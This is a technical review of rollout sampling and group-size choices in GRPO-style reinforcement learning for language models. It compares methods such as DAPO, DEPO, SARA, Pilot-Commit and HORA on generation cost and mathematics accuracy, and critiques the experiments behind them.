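*DAPO* samples until every group in the batch is mixed, a rule it calls dynamic sampling. The program generates each group in full before it discards the uniform ones. Uniform groups contribute only zeros to the average, so removing them only rescales it. Replacing them with new mixed groups reduces the noise in each update.

In the paper's tests on the AIME 2024 competition, adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised the score from 42 to 50. The gain came at the price of extra generations. If a fraction $\Phi$ of groups is mixed, filling a batch with $B$ mixed groups takes, with the discarded answers included, about

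$$\frac{BG}{\Phi}$$

generations. At the 26% that Nomand and colleagues measured, this is almost four times the cost of an ordinary batch.

Ordinary GRPO would get just as many mixed groups from those generations, but would spread them over more updates. Resampling keeps the number of mixed groups per update constant, which prevents updates from becoming noisier as the model solves more of its training problems.

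In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and counted how many generations, including discarded ones, each method needed to reach the same accuracy. GRPO used the same clipping range as DAPO, so the comparison between them mainly reflects their different sampling. Kim, Yang and colleagues also developed Pilot-Commit, the third method in the table.

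| Model and answers per prompt | GRPO, millions | DAPO, millions | Pilot-Commit, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 128 | 15.97 | 42.02 | 10.57 |
| 4B, 64 | 2.50 | not reached | 1.66 |
| 8B, 64 | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.04 |
| 14B, 64 | 4.10 | 4.92 | 2.15 |
| 1.5B, 16 | 1.97 | 4.49 | 1.93 |
| 4B, 16 | 0.73 | 1.69 | 0.51 |
| 8B, 16 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| 14B, 16 | 0.52 | not reached | 0.51 |

DAPO needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many generations as GRPO in the six settings where it reached the target. The set-up was somewhat unfavourable to DAPO because Kim and colleagues always sampled three times as many prompts as an update needed. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are also rarer with 64 or 128 answers per prompt, so resampling has less to fix.

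Resampling can save time even when it requires more generations. The *DAPO* paper argues that extra answers add little time in systems where the longest answers determine how long a batch takes. Using 64 processors and the 14B model, Kim and colleagues measured 248 seconds per step for GRPO and 453 for DAPO, although DAPO generated three times as many answers per step. At those speeds, reaching the target with 64 answers per prompt would take GRPO about 34 hours and DAPO about 25, because DAPO needed far fewer updates, though it used 20% more generations in total.

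### Predicting which prompts will be useful

A developer who wants more mixed groups from the same number of generations has to avoid generating uniform ones. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-reading network alongside the language model to predict each prompt's pass rate. For the first 100 steps, the network only learned from the results of ordinary training. After that, the language model answered only prompts with a predicted pass rate between 20% and 80%.

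If the prediction is right, all eight answers to a prompt in this range get the same reward at most 17% of the time. The filter also removes some useful prompts. At a pass rate of 10%, for example, 57% of groups would have had mixed rewards.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with eight answers per prompt and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The processor hours below include the time spent on answers that DAPO discarded.

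| Method | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter instead of resampling | 40.3% | 530 |

DEPO gained 1.5 points over GRPO with almost the same compute. Some of DAPO's gain probably came from its other changes to the algorithm, and the method in the last row keeps those changes but avoids the extra compute of resampling. With a 7B model, DEPO's advantage over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points on three training sets. It was smallest on the set whose problems already suited the model, which had fewer useless prompts to remove.

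### Stopping a group early

A prediction can be wrong, especially when the model is changing quickly. The first few answers to a prompt are more direct evidence. Once a group contains both a correct and a wrong answer, it will remain mixed whatever comes next. If the first $n$ of $G$ answers all have the same mark, and every pass rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the full group will be mixed is

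$$\frac{G-n}{G+1}$$

Nomand and colleagues base a method called SARA on this formula. It starts with two answers per prompt and abandons a group when the chance of a mixed result falls below 45%. With a group size of eight, this happens after four identical marks, when the chance is 4/9 (44%). SARA then uses the remaining generations on new prompts.

Early stopping loses some mixed groups. At a pass rate of 10%, the first four answers are all wrong 66% of the time, while all eight answers in a full group get the same reward only 43% of the time. Early stopping therefore removes more hard prompts than resampling does. Across the training data, Nomand and colleagues put the loss from wrongly abandoned groups at 8.6%.

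The experiments compared SARA with ordinary sampling, resampling, and dynamics-predictive sampling (DPS), which predicts a prompt's difficulty from its earlier results. Training lasted 300 updates with each method. The accuracies are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Generations, millions | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.15 | 46.5% | 53.0% |
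| DPS | 0.15 | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| SARA | 0.49 | 53.3% | 59.5% |
| Resampling | 0.63 | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| SARA with DPS | 0.21 | 54.9% | 61.1% |

SARA used 22% fewer generations than resampling but still needed three times as many as DPS to reach about the same accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right prompts before generating any answers. Ordinary sampling had only a quarter of resampling's generations, so the comparison does not show how it would have done with more updates. The runs also used small models on a single processor.

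*Selective Rollout* (2026) stops even earlier, ending all the answers in a group before they are finished when they have converged and are unlikely to get different rewards. It applies this to agents, whose multi-step attempts took up about 95% of the training time in its set-up.

### Giving some prompts more generations

Pilot-Commit, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses some of the answers it generates to choose prompts. When the group size is 64, it starts with three times as many prompts as the update needs and generates 16 answers to each. It keeps prompts for which between 12.5% and 75% of these answers are correct, and generates 48 more answers for each one it uses. It saves harder prompts for a later pass through the data, and permanently removes prompts from the training set if all 16 answers are correct.

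Each Pilot-Commit step takes 12,288 generations, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for DAPO. Even counting the test answers, Pilot-Commit reached the target with 33% to 48% fewer generations than GRPO in the four settings with large groups. With 16 answers per prompt, half of each group goes into the test, and the saving was about 25% to 30% for two models and almost nothing for the other two.

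Removing solved prompts appears to be fairly safe. In a separate GRPO run, 81% of the prompts the model fully solved in its second pass were still fully solved in the third. For the 1.5B model with groups of 128, removing solved prompts cut the average number of generations per step by 23% and changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. But Pilot-Commit uses up prompts quickly, and GRPO reached higher accuracy with the same number of prompts, so Pilot-Commit suits developers who are short of computing power rather than prompts.

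Hit-Utility Optimal Rollout Allocation (HORA), the method of Wang and colleagues, does the opposite with the hardest prompts. It generates eight answers for every prompt, then distributes the rest of a fixed budget averaging 32 answers per prompt. Each further answer goes to the prompt where it most increases the chance of getting at least one new correct answer.

If all eight answers were correct, the next one has an estimated 90% chance of being correct. A second extra answer adds 8 points to the chance that at least one of the extras is correct, and a third adds 1.4. If all eight were wrong, the first three extra answers add 10, 8 and 7 points. The gain falls so slowly that prompts with all wrong answers can receive a very large number of extra ones. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B, these prompts made up 15% of the total but received 58% of the flexible budget. On average, each got 104 extra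 answers and ended with 3.6 correct ones.

HORA and GRPO used the same number of generations, and HORA discarded none. HORA mainly improved pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ answers to a test problem is correct. With $K$ at 256 or 1,024, it was better than GRPO on ten of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, equal on one and worse on one. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, rose on all four benchmarks with the 7B model but was about the same with the smaller models. Some of the pass@K gains come from very few problems. For example, the 7B model's increase from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2025 is a difference of two of the 30 problems.

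With a 3B model, allocating the whole flexible budget to prompts with no correct answers gave lower pass@1 than HORA on all four benchmarks, and lower pass@1,024 on AIME 2025 (56.7% compared with 70.0%). HORA's advantage on AIME 2025 also disappeared when the average group size fell from 32 to 16, which left only eight answers per prompt to redistribute.

HORA and Pilot-Commit measure different things, so their results are compatible. In HORA's run, finding a correct answer to a very hard prompt takes about 29 generations, which is a lot of compute if the aim is to raise average accuracy quickly. Finding one can still help the model keep its ability to solve difficult problems occasionally, which pass@K measures.

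*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRoll, which chooses the prompt for each new answer after checking the previous one. It looks up each choice in a table computed before training. The version in the main tests tries to maximize the smallest reward variance of any prompt in the batch, so it generates fewer answers for prompts that already have mixed rewards and more for prompts that don't.

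AdaRoll had higher accuracy than GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, with both averaging eight answers per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 42.6% to 48.6% on the MATH benchmark, but Qwen2-Math-1.5B rose only from 77.8% to 77.9% on GSM8K. Gains tended to be larger when the training problems varied more in difficulty. The accuracy tables have no error bars, and Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose this objective from six by comparing test results, which may somewhat overstate its advantage. The other five also outperformed GRPO in most cases.

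AdaRoll may be difficult to scale because the table grows very quickly with the number of prompts. In one experiment, each processor's table covered only four prompts and 16 answers. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead relies on past results. It generates fewer answers for prompts that repeatedly produce uniform groups, and fewer in total when a round's prompts have recently been uninformative.

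### Are the advantages in mixed groups biased?

Leaving out uniform groups has a statistical side effect, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, analyse. A mixed group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. For a prompt with a pass rate of 10%, the baseline is therefore too high in every mixed group. Its average over mixed groups is

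$$\frac{p\,(1-p^{G-1})}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

At a pass rate of 10%, this gives 0.50 for groups of two, 0.18 for groups of eight and 0.12 for groups of 16. On average, advantages are therefore too low for hard prompts (pass rate below 50%) and too high for easy ones. The error is zero at 50%. Yang and colleagues point out that it also averages to zero when uniform groups are included.

| Mixed groups of eight | Average advantage | With the true pass rate as baseline |
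|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt ($p=0.1$), correct answer | +0.79 | +0.90 |
| Hard prompt ($p=0.1$), wrong answer | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Easy prompt ($p=0.9$), correct answer | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Easy prompt ($p=0.9$), wrong answer | −0.79 | −0.90 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts are penalised too little. At these pass rates, almost all of that shortfall comes from including each answer in its own baseline, which multiplies every advantage by 7/8. Leaving out uniform groups mainly affects the other two rows, where it makes the penalty for wrong answers to hard prompts and the credit for correct answers to easy prompts too large.

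The average update still points in the right direction despite these errors. Uniform groups contribute zero, so a prompt's average update over all groups equals its average over mixed groups times the chance of a mixed group. For a pass rate of 10% and groups of eight, the average over mixed groups points the same way as the overall average but is 1/0.57 = 1.76 times as long. With resampling, such a prompt enters the batch only 57% of the time, which exactly offsets the longer update. DAPO's resampling therefore leaves the balance between prompts unchanged, but Pilot-Commit's thresholds and SARA's early stopping change it.

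Yang and colleagues correct the advantages by comparing each group's pass rate with a running average of the model's recent accuracy. If the group did worse than this average, their method gives more weight to its correct answers and less to its wrong ones, and it does the reverse if the group did better. The adjustment grows with the distance from the average.

In tests of the method, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The 4B model gained 3.4 points on the harder MATH-500 problems, while its results on the easier ones changed little. The method used the same number of generations as GRPO, so the gain did not come from extra sampling. A likely explanation is that it gives rare successes more weight than GRPO does, rather than removing a harmful bias, since the average update already pointed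 the right way. With a fixed threshold of 0.4 instead of the running average, the 4B model still reached 48.1%, which preserved about three quarters of the gain.

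## With a fixed number of generations, how many should go to each prompt?

Some methods vary the number of answers per prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues do using predicted pass rates, but most developers choose one group size before training starts and use it for the whole run. A batch of 1,024 generations can hold four answers to each of 256 prompts, 128 answers to each of eight prompts, or anything in between. Using more prompts makes the batch more representative of the training problems, while generating more answers per prompt gives a better baseline and fewer uniform groups.

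### The best size in theory

Zhou and colleagues derive the best compromise from their formula for the error of an update, $c_1/B+c_2/(BG)+c_3/(BG^2)$. If the number of generations $N=BG$ is fixed, then $B=N/G$ and the error becomes

$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G}\Big)$$

The first term, from the choice of prompts, grows with the group size because fewer prompts fit into the batch, while the last, from estimating the baseline, shrinks. The total is smallest when these two terms are equal, at

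$$G^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_3}{c_1}}$$

Large groups are therefore best when different prompts update the model in similar directions, and small groups are best when the directions are very different. $N$ does not appear in the result, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best group size depends only on the model and the training data, not on the batch size or the number of updates.

In the earlier example, the variance between the true gradients of different prompts was 2% of one answer's noise. The table extends that example to more group sizes and adds a case where the prompts are much more alike. Errors are scaled so that 1 is the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline and identical prompts.

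| Answers per prompt | Error, prompts differ by 2% | Error, prompts differ by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.30 | 1.08 |
| 128 | 3.57 | 1.14 |

The best group size is 8 in one case and 32 in the other, but the error changes little around the minimum. When the prompts are alike, every size from 8 to 128 gives an error within 9% of the lowest. An experiment would need very precise measurements to find the best size, but it should easily show that groups of two are worse.

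The formula also may not give the best split, because Zhou and colleagues derived it by minimising an upper limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, rather than the shortfall itself. The constants in the limit are the largest values that could occur at any point in training. In their experiments, they looked for the best size by training with each candidate size, which tests whether the best size stays constant but not whether it equals $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$.

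### Tests with equal numbers of generations

For the first test, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with 1,024 generations per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. They trained five times with each size and measured accuracy after 200, 300, 400, 600 and 800 updates. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, though groups of 16 came very close after 300 and 800 updates. Most of the differences between sizes were not statistically significant.

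The runs also differed in how often they repeated problems. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. Over 800 updates, a run with groups of four goes through all of them 27 times, while a run with groups of 128 doesn't complete one pass. The theory assumes that every batch draws new problems from an unlimited supply, so it ignores any harm from repetition.

A second test used the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, with 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 generations per update. The best group sizes were 64, 64 and 128, respectively. But each of the 18 results comes from a single run, and all lie between 74.9% and 78.2%. With 1,024 generations, groups of four reached 76.8%, groups of eight 74.9% and groups of sixteen 77.5%. If accuracy rose smoothly to one best size and then fell, it would not dip at groups of eight, so chance probably moves these results by a point or two.

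Batch size made almost no difference either. Averaged over all group sizes, accuracy was 76.8% with 1,024 generations per update, 77.3% with 2,048 and 77.1% with 4,096. In theory, a batch four times as large cuts the error of an update to a quarter. If a reduction that large had no visible effect on accuracy, the much smaller differences between splits would be very hard to detect.

### Two answers against sixteen

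*It Takes Two*, by Wu and colleagues, suggests that far smaller groups can be enough. They compared groups of two with groups of sixteen when training two Qwen2.5-Math models and a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training it on R1's answers. The training problems came from MATH or from a 7,500-problem sample of DAPO's dataset. Wu and colleagues tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem. They report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the generations and 21% of the training time.

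The table gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, 2 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO sample | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
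| Qwen 7B, DAPO sample | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

The 98.1% figure compares final scores, which include what the models could already do before training. Groups of two kept about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy overall, and 85% for the DeepSeek-distilled model.

That model also had the largest single loss. Its pass@32 on AIME 2025 rose from 42.8% to 56.4% with groups of sixteen but only to 46.8% with groups of two, a gap of about three problems on a 30-problem test. When the two Qwen models trained on DAPO's problems, average accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition was lower with groups of two, by 4.4 points for the smaller model and 4.9 points for the larger one. Some results favored groups of two. In the same run, they gave the larger model a pass@32 that was 4.3 points higher on AMC 2023 and 5.4 points higher on OlympiadBench.

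The comparison does not show which group size improves the model more per generation, because the runs used different numbers of generations. Every run went through its problems ten times, so groups of two used 150,000 generations and groups of sixteen used 1.2 million. Nobody knows how groups of sixteen would have done after 150,000. If they had already gained most of their final accuracy by then, the small groups would have finished earlier but had no advantage per generation.

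The unequal totals matter most for hard problems. Wu and colleagues prove that generating a fixed number of answers in pairs, over several visits to a problem, is at least as likely to produce a correct one as generating them all in one visit, as long as the pass rate doesn't fall between visits. But in these runs each problem got 20 attempts with groups of two and 160 with groups of sixteen. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160. This difference may help explain the loss on AIME 2025.

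The two settings differed in the number and size of their updates as well as in group size. Each update used 512 generations, either from 256 prompts in groups of two or from 32 prompts in groups of sixteen. Training therefore took about 290 updates with groups of two and about 2,340 with groups of sixteen. To compensate, Wu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by eight for the groups of two.

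In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues came closer to comparing group sizes at equal compute by plotting accuracy against elapsed time. When both answers in a group of two received the same reward, they replaced the group with a new one, as in DAPO. Groups of two reached higher accuracy in less time than ordinary groups of sixteen, which had no resampling. This result supports small groups more directly than the 98.1% figure does, though the resampling may account for part of the gain.

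*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its experiment has a similar weakness. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training with groups of four gave higher accuracy than groups of two, and groups of eight did only marginally better. But larger groups used more generations per update, so the extra data could explain the gain. Models trained with groups of two also drifted further from the reference model. With DAPO, which has no penalty for such drift, they performed poorly and wrote noticeably shorter answers. Lian recommends raising the penalty when groups are small, but too strong a penalty also reduced accuracy.

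### Tuning the learning rate for every split

Comparing group sizes at a single learning rate favours whichever size that rate suits. To avoid this, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) tried at least three learning rates for each of ten splits between prompts and answers per prompt. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 38,000 competition-style problems for 250 updates, with two runs per setting, and tested the model on 500 other problems, on which the untrained model scored 37.5%.

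Koyluoglu did this with prompts drawn at random and with a curriculum, a rule that chooses which prompts to train on. The curriculum sorts the prompts into nine bins by how many of the untrained model's eight answers to each are correct. During training, it draws mostly from the bins where rewards currently vary most.

| Prompts × answers | Best rate, random prompts | Accuracy, random prompts | Best rate, curriculum | Accuracy, curriculum |
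|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 40.48% | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 41.12% |
| 8 × 8 | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 40.24% | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 42.25% |
| 4 × 16 | $10^{-5}$ | 41.64% | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 41.31% |
| 32 × 4 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 40.87% | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 42.94% |
| 16 × 8 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 41.43% | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 42.30% |
| 8 × 16 | $10^{-5}$ | 41.45% | $4\times10^{-5}$ | 42.25% |
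| 4 × 32 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 41.59% | $10^{-5}$ | 42.53% |

The best split was four prompts with 16 answers each when prompts were random, and 32 prompts with four answers each under the curriculum. According to Koyluoglu, random sampling can avoid uniform groups only by making groups larger. The share of uniform groups fell from 62% with four answers per prompt to 31% with 32 answers. The curriculum avoids most uniform groups through its choice of prompts, so it can use small groups and gain from a wider range of problems.

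The data fit only part of this explanation. Across the ten splits, the curriculum's gain in accuracy correlated with the variety of difficulty within each batch (0.88), but not with the share of uniform groups that the curriculum removed. When Koyluoglu increased this variety directly while keeping the split the same, however, accuracy improved much less than the correlation suggested.

Many of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The standard errors in the paper imply a standard error of about 0.6 points for each two-run average, so the 0.7-point gap between the best and worst splits of 128 random generations is little evidence that one split is better than another. A run with four prompts and four answers each reached 40.95%, matching 32 × 4 with an eighth as many generations.

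The curriculum also required about 304,000 extra generations to sort the problems, eight for each, while the largest of the 250-update runs used 32,000. A developer who reuses the same bins can spread these generations over many runs, but for a single run, sorting takes more generations than the curriculum could save.

The learning rate mattered more than the split. With four prompts and four answers each, random sampling reached 40.95% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but only 36.89% at $2\times10^{-5}$, below the untrained model's score. Using the same rate for both methods also distorted the comparison between them. The curriculum's average advantage was 0.26 points when both used $10^{-5}$, 1.31 points when both used $2\times10^{-5}$, and 0.64 points when each used its own best rate.

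Developers often avoid such a search by adjusting the learning rate with a rule. Wu and colleagues raised it in proportion to the number of prompts per update. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for batches of 8,192 generations. Leaving the rate unchanged made training slow, raising it in proportion to batch size made training unstable, and raising it with the square root of batch size worked best. Under the square-root rule, the two settings in *It Takes Two* would have had the same learning rate, since both used 512 generations per update. No rule based only on the number of generations matches Koyluoglu's results, in which the best rates for three ways of splitting 64 random generations differed by a factor of eight.

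### Groups of 512

Much larger groups may help a model that has stopped improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5B model that had plateaued by the end of 3,000 updates with 16 answers per prompt. They continued training it with either 16 answers to each of 512 prompts or 512 answers to each of 128 prompts. The table includes generations that they discarded because every answer in the group had the same result.

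| Training after the plateau | Generations, millions | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 answers, 225 updates | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 answers, 535 updates | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 answers, 107 updates | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 answers, 191 updates | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

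After a similar number of generations, groups of 512 were ahead of groups of 16 by 0.6 points in both mathematics and code and by 1.3 points on the puzzles. The processors also produced 72 answers per second instead of 37, partly because answers to the same prompt can share some of the computation. With groups of 512, 62% of the generations came from mixed groups, compared with 41% with groups of 16.

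Liu and colleagues explain the advantage by how an update affects answers that weren't sampled. An update moves probability between the sampled answers, but it also changes the probability of all the others, so a correct answer that is missing from the group can lose probability. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. They prove for a simplified single update that the possible harm shrinks as the group grows.

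They also ran a simulation in which 10,000 of 128,000 choices were correct. Some correct choices lost probability with small groups, but none did with very large groups. Every group size got 1,000 updates, though, so the largest groups used thousands of times as many samples as the smallest. The simulation therefore doesn't show that large groups make better use of a fixed number of samples.

The training runs have a similar problem. Each update with groups of 512 used eight times as many generations as an update with groups of 16, and Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate by the square root of eight. A model that has plateaued may just need less noisy updates, which it could also get from more prompts. A run with 16 answers to each of 4,096 prompts would have separated the effect of larger groups from that of more generations per update.

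Liu and colleagues also did not test any sizes between 16 and 512. At equal training time, the advantage averaged 0.33 points across more than 10,000 test problems. This is statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for variation between problems, not between training runs.

### Why the best size can grow with the budget

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using about 120,000 processor-hours. They tested between 32 and 1,024 prompts per update and between 8 and 2,048 answers per prompt. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used two sets of training problems, an easy one with pass rates between 30% and 60% and a hard one with pass rates of at most 6.25%.

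In the first experiment, every update used 32 prompts. Accuracy rose quickly at first with small groups but then levelled off, while with larger groups it rose more slowly but reached a higher level. The best group size therefore grew with the total number of generations. On the easy problems it stopped growing at 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard problems it stopped growing at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy.

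The theory of Zhou and colleagues predicts this when the number of prompts per update is fixed, although it seems to contradict their claim that the best size doesn't depend on the budget. Smaller groups allow more updates, but each update is less accurate. Small groups are better when the budget is small because the model has not had enough updates. Once the budget is large, noise limits learning, and larger groups reduce it. Very large groups bring no further benefit because the error from having only 32 prompts remains.

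A second experiment by Cheng and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They fixed the batch at 8,192 generations and varied only how it was divided among prompts and the number of updates. According to the formula, the best group size should not have changed with the number of updates. But it grew with more updates on the easy problems, and went up and down without a clear pattern on the hard ones.

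The limited supply of problems is a likely reason that large groups do better in long runs. With eight answers per prompt, a batch of 8,192 answers covers 1,024 of the 6,000 easy problems, so the model sees all of them every six updates. With 256 answers per prompt, one pass takes 188 updates. Cheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of large groups to the overfitting that occurs when small groups repeat problems so often. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited number of prompts also caused the shift from 64 to 128 answers per prompt in their results on MATH.

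The largest useful group size also depends on the number of training problems. With 6,000 problems, accuracy on new problems kept rising up to groups of 512. With only 500, groups of 256 did best and groups of 512 led to overfitting, because more answers to the same problems could not make up for having too few different ones.

When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of prompts, answers and updates together, the best group size still grew with the budget. The number of prompts per update mattered little within a moderate range. They recommend first choosing a group size for the budget, then the fewest prompts per update that keep training stable, and using the remaining generations for more updates.

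The other experiments may disagree partly because they used different total numbers of generations. Larger groups tended to do better in the experiments with more generations. With random prompts, Koyluoglu's best group size was 16, in 250-update runs of at most 32,000 generations. Zhou and colleagues found that 32 was best on GSM8K, with between 300,000 and 800,000 generations. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, 512 was better than 16 after more than 10 million generations. But the models, problems and learning rates also differed, so this is only a rough pattern.

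### Easy and hard prompts

Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size was smaller on the hard problems, even though larger groups are more likely to include a correct answer. Many of these problems stayed unsolved whatever the group size, and larger groups spent more generations on them. Smaller groups left more updates for the problems the model had begun to solve.

Even when a prompt is solvable, getting a small mixed group takes fewer attempts than getting a large one. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, work with robots, for which every attempt is expensive. They calculate that at a pass rate of 10%, getting one mixed group takes about 12 attempts with groups of four and about 14 with groups of eight, even though groups of four waste a larger share of attempts. But a group of eight contains twice as many answers to learn from, so these counts alone don't show which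 size is better.

The choice of split also mattered less on hard problems. On easy problems, changing the number of answers per prompt changed the accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' model by up to 9.2 points, and changing the number of prompts changed it by up to 1.9 points. On hard problems, the number of answers per prompt made a difference of up to 3.1 points and the number of prompts up to 2.2.

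The best group size also depends on how the developer measures success. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of four answers was correct and how often all four were. On easy problems, the best group size was larger for getting all four right, because the model could already find a correct answer and mainly needed to become more reliable. On hard problems, the best size was larger for getting at least one right, because larger groups helped the model solve more problems at least once. On problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups raised the chance of at least one success but lowered average accuracy.

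Larger groups also spread progress more evenly across problems. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, which Cheng and colleagues call interference. They compared groups of 8 and 128 after the same number of generations. Groups of 8 left more easy problems with a pass rate near zero, even though the model had solved each of them at least 30% of the time before training. Groups of 128 produced more uniform pass rates and left fewer hard problems completely unsolved.

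## Do pairs or groups train better reasoning?

An update that uses all eight answers in a group is less noisy than one that uses a single pair, but the experiments on group size suggest that reducing noise often makes little difference to accuracy. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta and New York University compared pairs with groups directly by training the same model with DPO and with GRPO, using the same problems and verifier. They also varied the age of the answers that DPO learned from.

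### How the Meta study worked

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection of school and competition problems. The team removed proofs because a program cannot check them by matching answers, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and synthetic problems because their reference answers may be wrong. About 261,000 problems remained, and the team held back 1,980 for validation and another 1,980 for testing.

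For each prompt, DPO trained on one random pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, while GRPO trained on all eight answers. Neither method could learn from roughly half of the prompts, because the answers to each were all correct or all incorrect.

Two copies of the model ran side by side, one generating answers and the other training on them. After every $s$ updates, the training copy's parameters were transferred to the generating copy, and the team varied $s$. In online training $s$ was 1, so the answers always came from the current model. In semi-online training $s$ was 10 or 100, so an answer could come from a model up to 99 updates old. In offline training the generating copy never changed, so every answer came from the original model. The team ran GRPO only online because they thought its use on older answers lacked a clear theoretical basis.

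| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 ± 1.6% | 33.9 ± 0.6% | 23.7 ± 5.2% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 ± 1.6% | 36.4 ± 0.6% | 28.8 ± 7.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 ± 1.2% | 39.3 ± 0.4% | 35.1 ± 5.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 ± 1.1% | 39.4 ± 0.5% | 31.4 ± 4.3% |
| Online DPO | 58.7 ± 1.2% | 39.6 ± 0.5% | 32.9 ± 5.2% |
| GRPO | 58.1 ± 1.3% | 38.8 ± 0.5% | 33.6 ± 5.1% |

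The accuracies are averages over 50 sampled answers per problem. Lanchantin and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors, but with 500 problems, the standard error from random sampling can be at most 0.3 points. The figures must describe the spread between single rounds of sampling, so the averages are more precise than they look. But the ± figures leave out variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so differences of a point or so between the last four rows could be due to chance. Offline DPO scored below all four on every test, by 3.5 to 5.2 points on MATH-500 and by 2.4 to 3.2 on NuminaMath.

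### Fresh answers or a different loss?

Because the study includes online DPO, it can separate two changes that many comparisons make together.

| Change | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From offline to online DPO | +5.0 | +3.2 | +4.1 |
| From online DPO to GRPO | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.7 |

Nearly all of the gain came from fresh answers. Anyone who compared only offline DPO and GRPO would have found a 4.4-point gap on MATH-500 and might have credited it to using groups.

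Comparisons of DPO with PPO in 2024 had this problem, because DPO in its original form learned from stored answers while PPO kept generating new ones. Lanchantin and colleagues cite work from that year by Shusheng Xu and others as evidence that DPO performed worse than PPO. Versions of DPO that rebuilt their pairs with the updated model did much better than the offline version.

In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO used newer answers than offline DPO and also refreshed the reference model. Offline DPO kept the original reference, which held the model closer to its starting point. This difference may account for some of the 5 points. In the runs on open-ended requests, however, every method kept the original reference, and online DPO still did far better than offline DPO.

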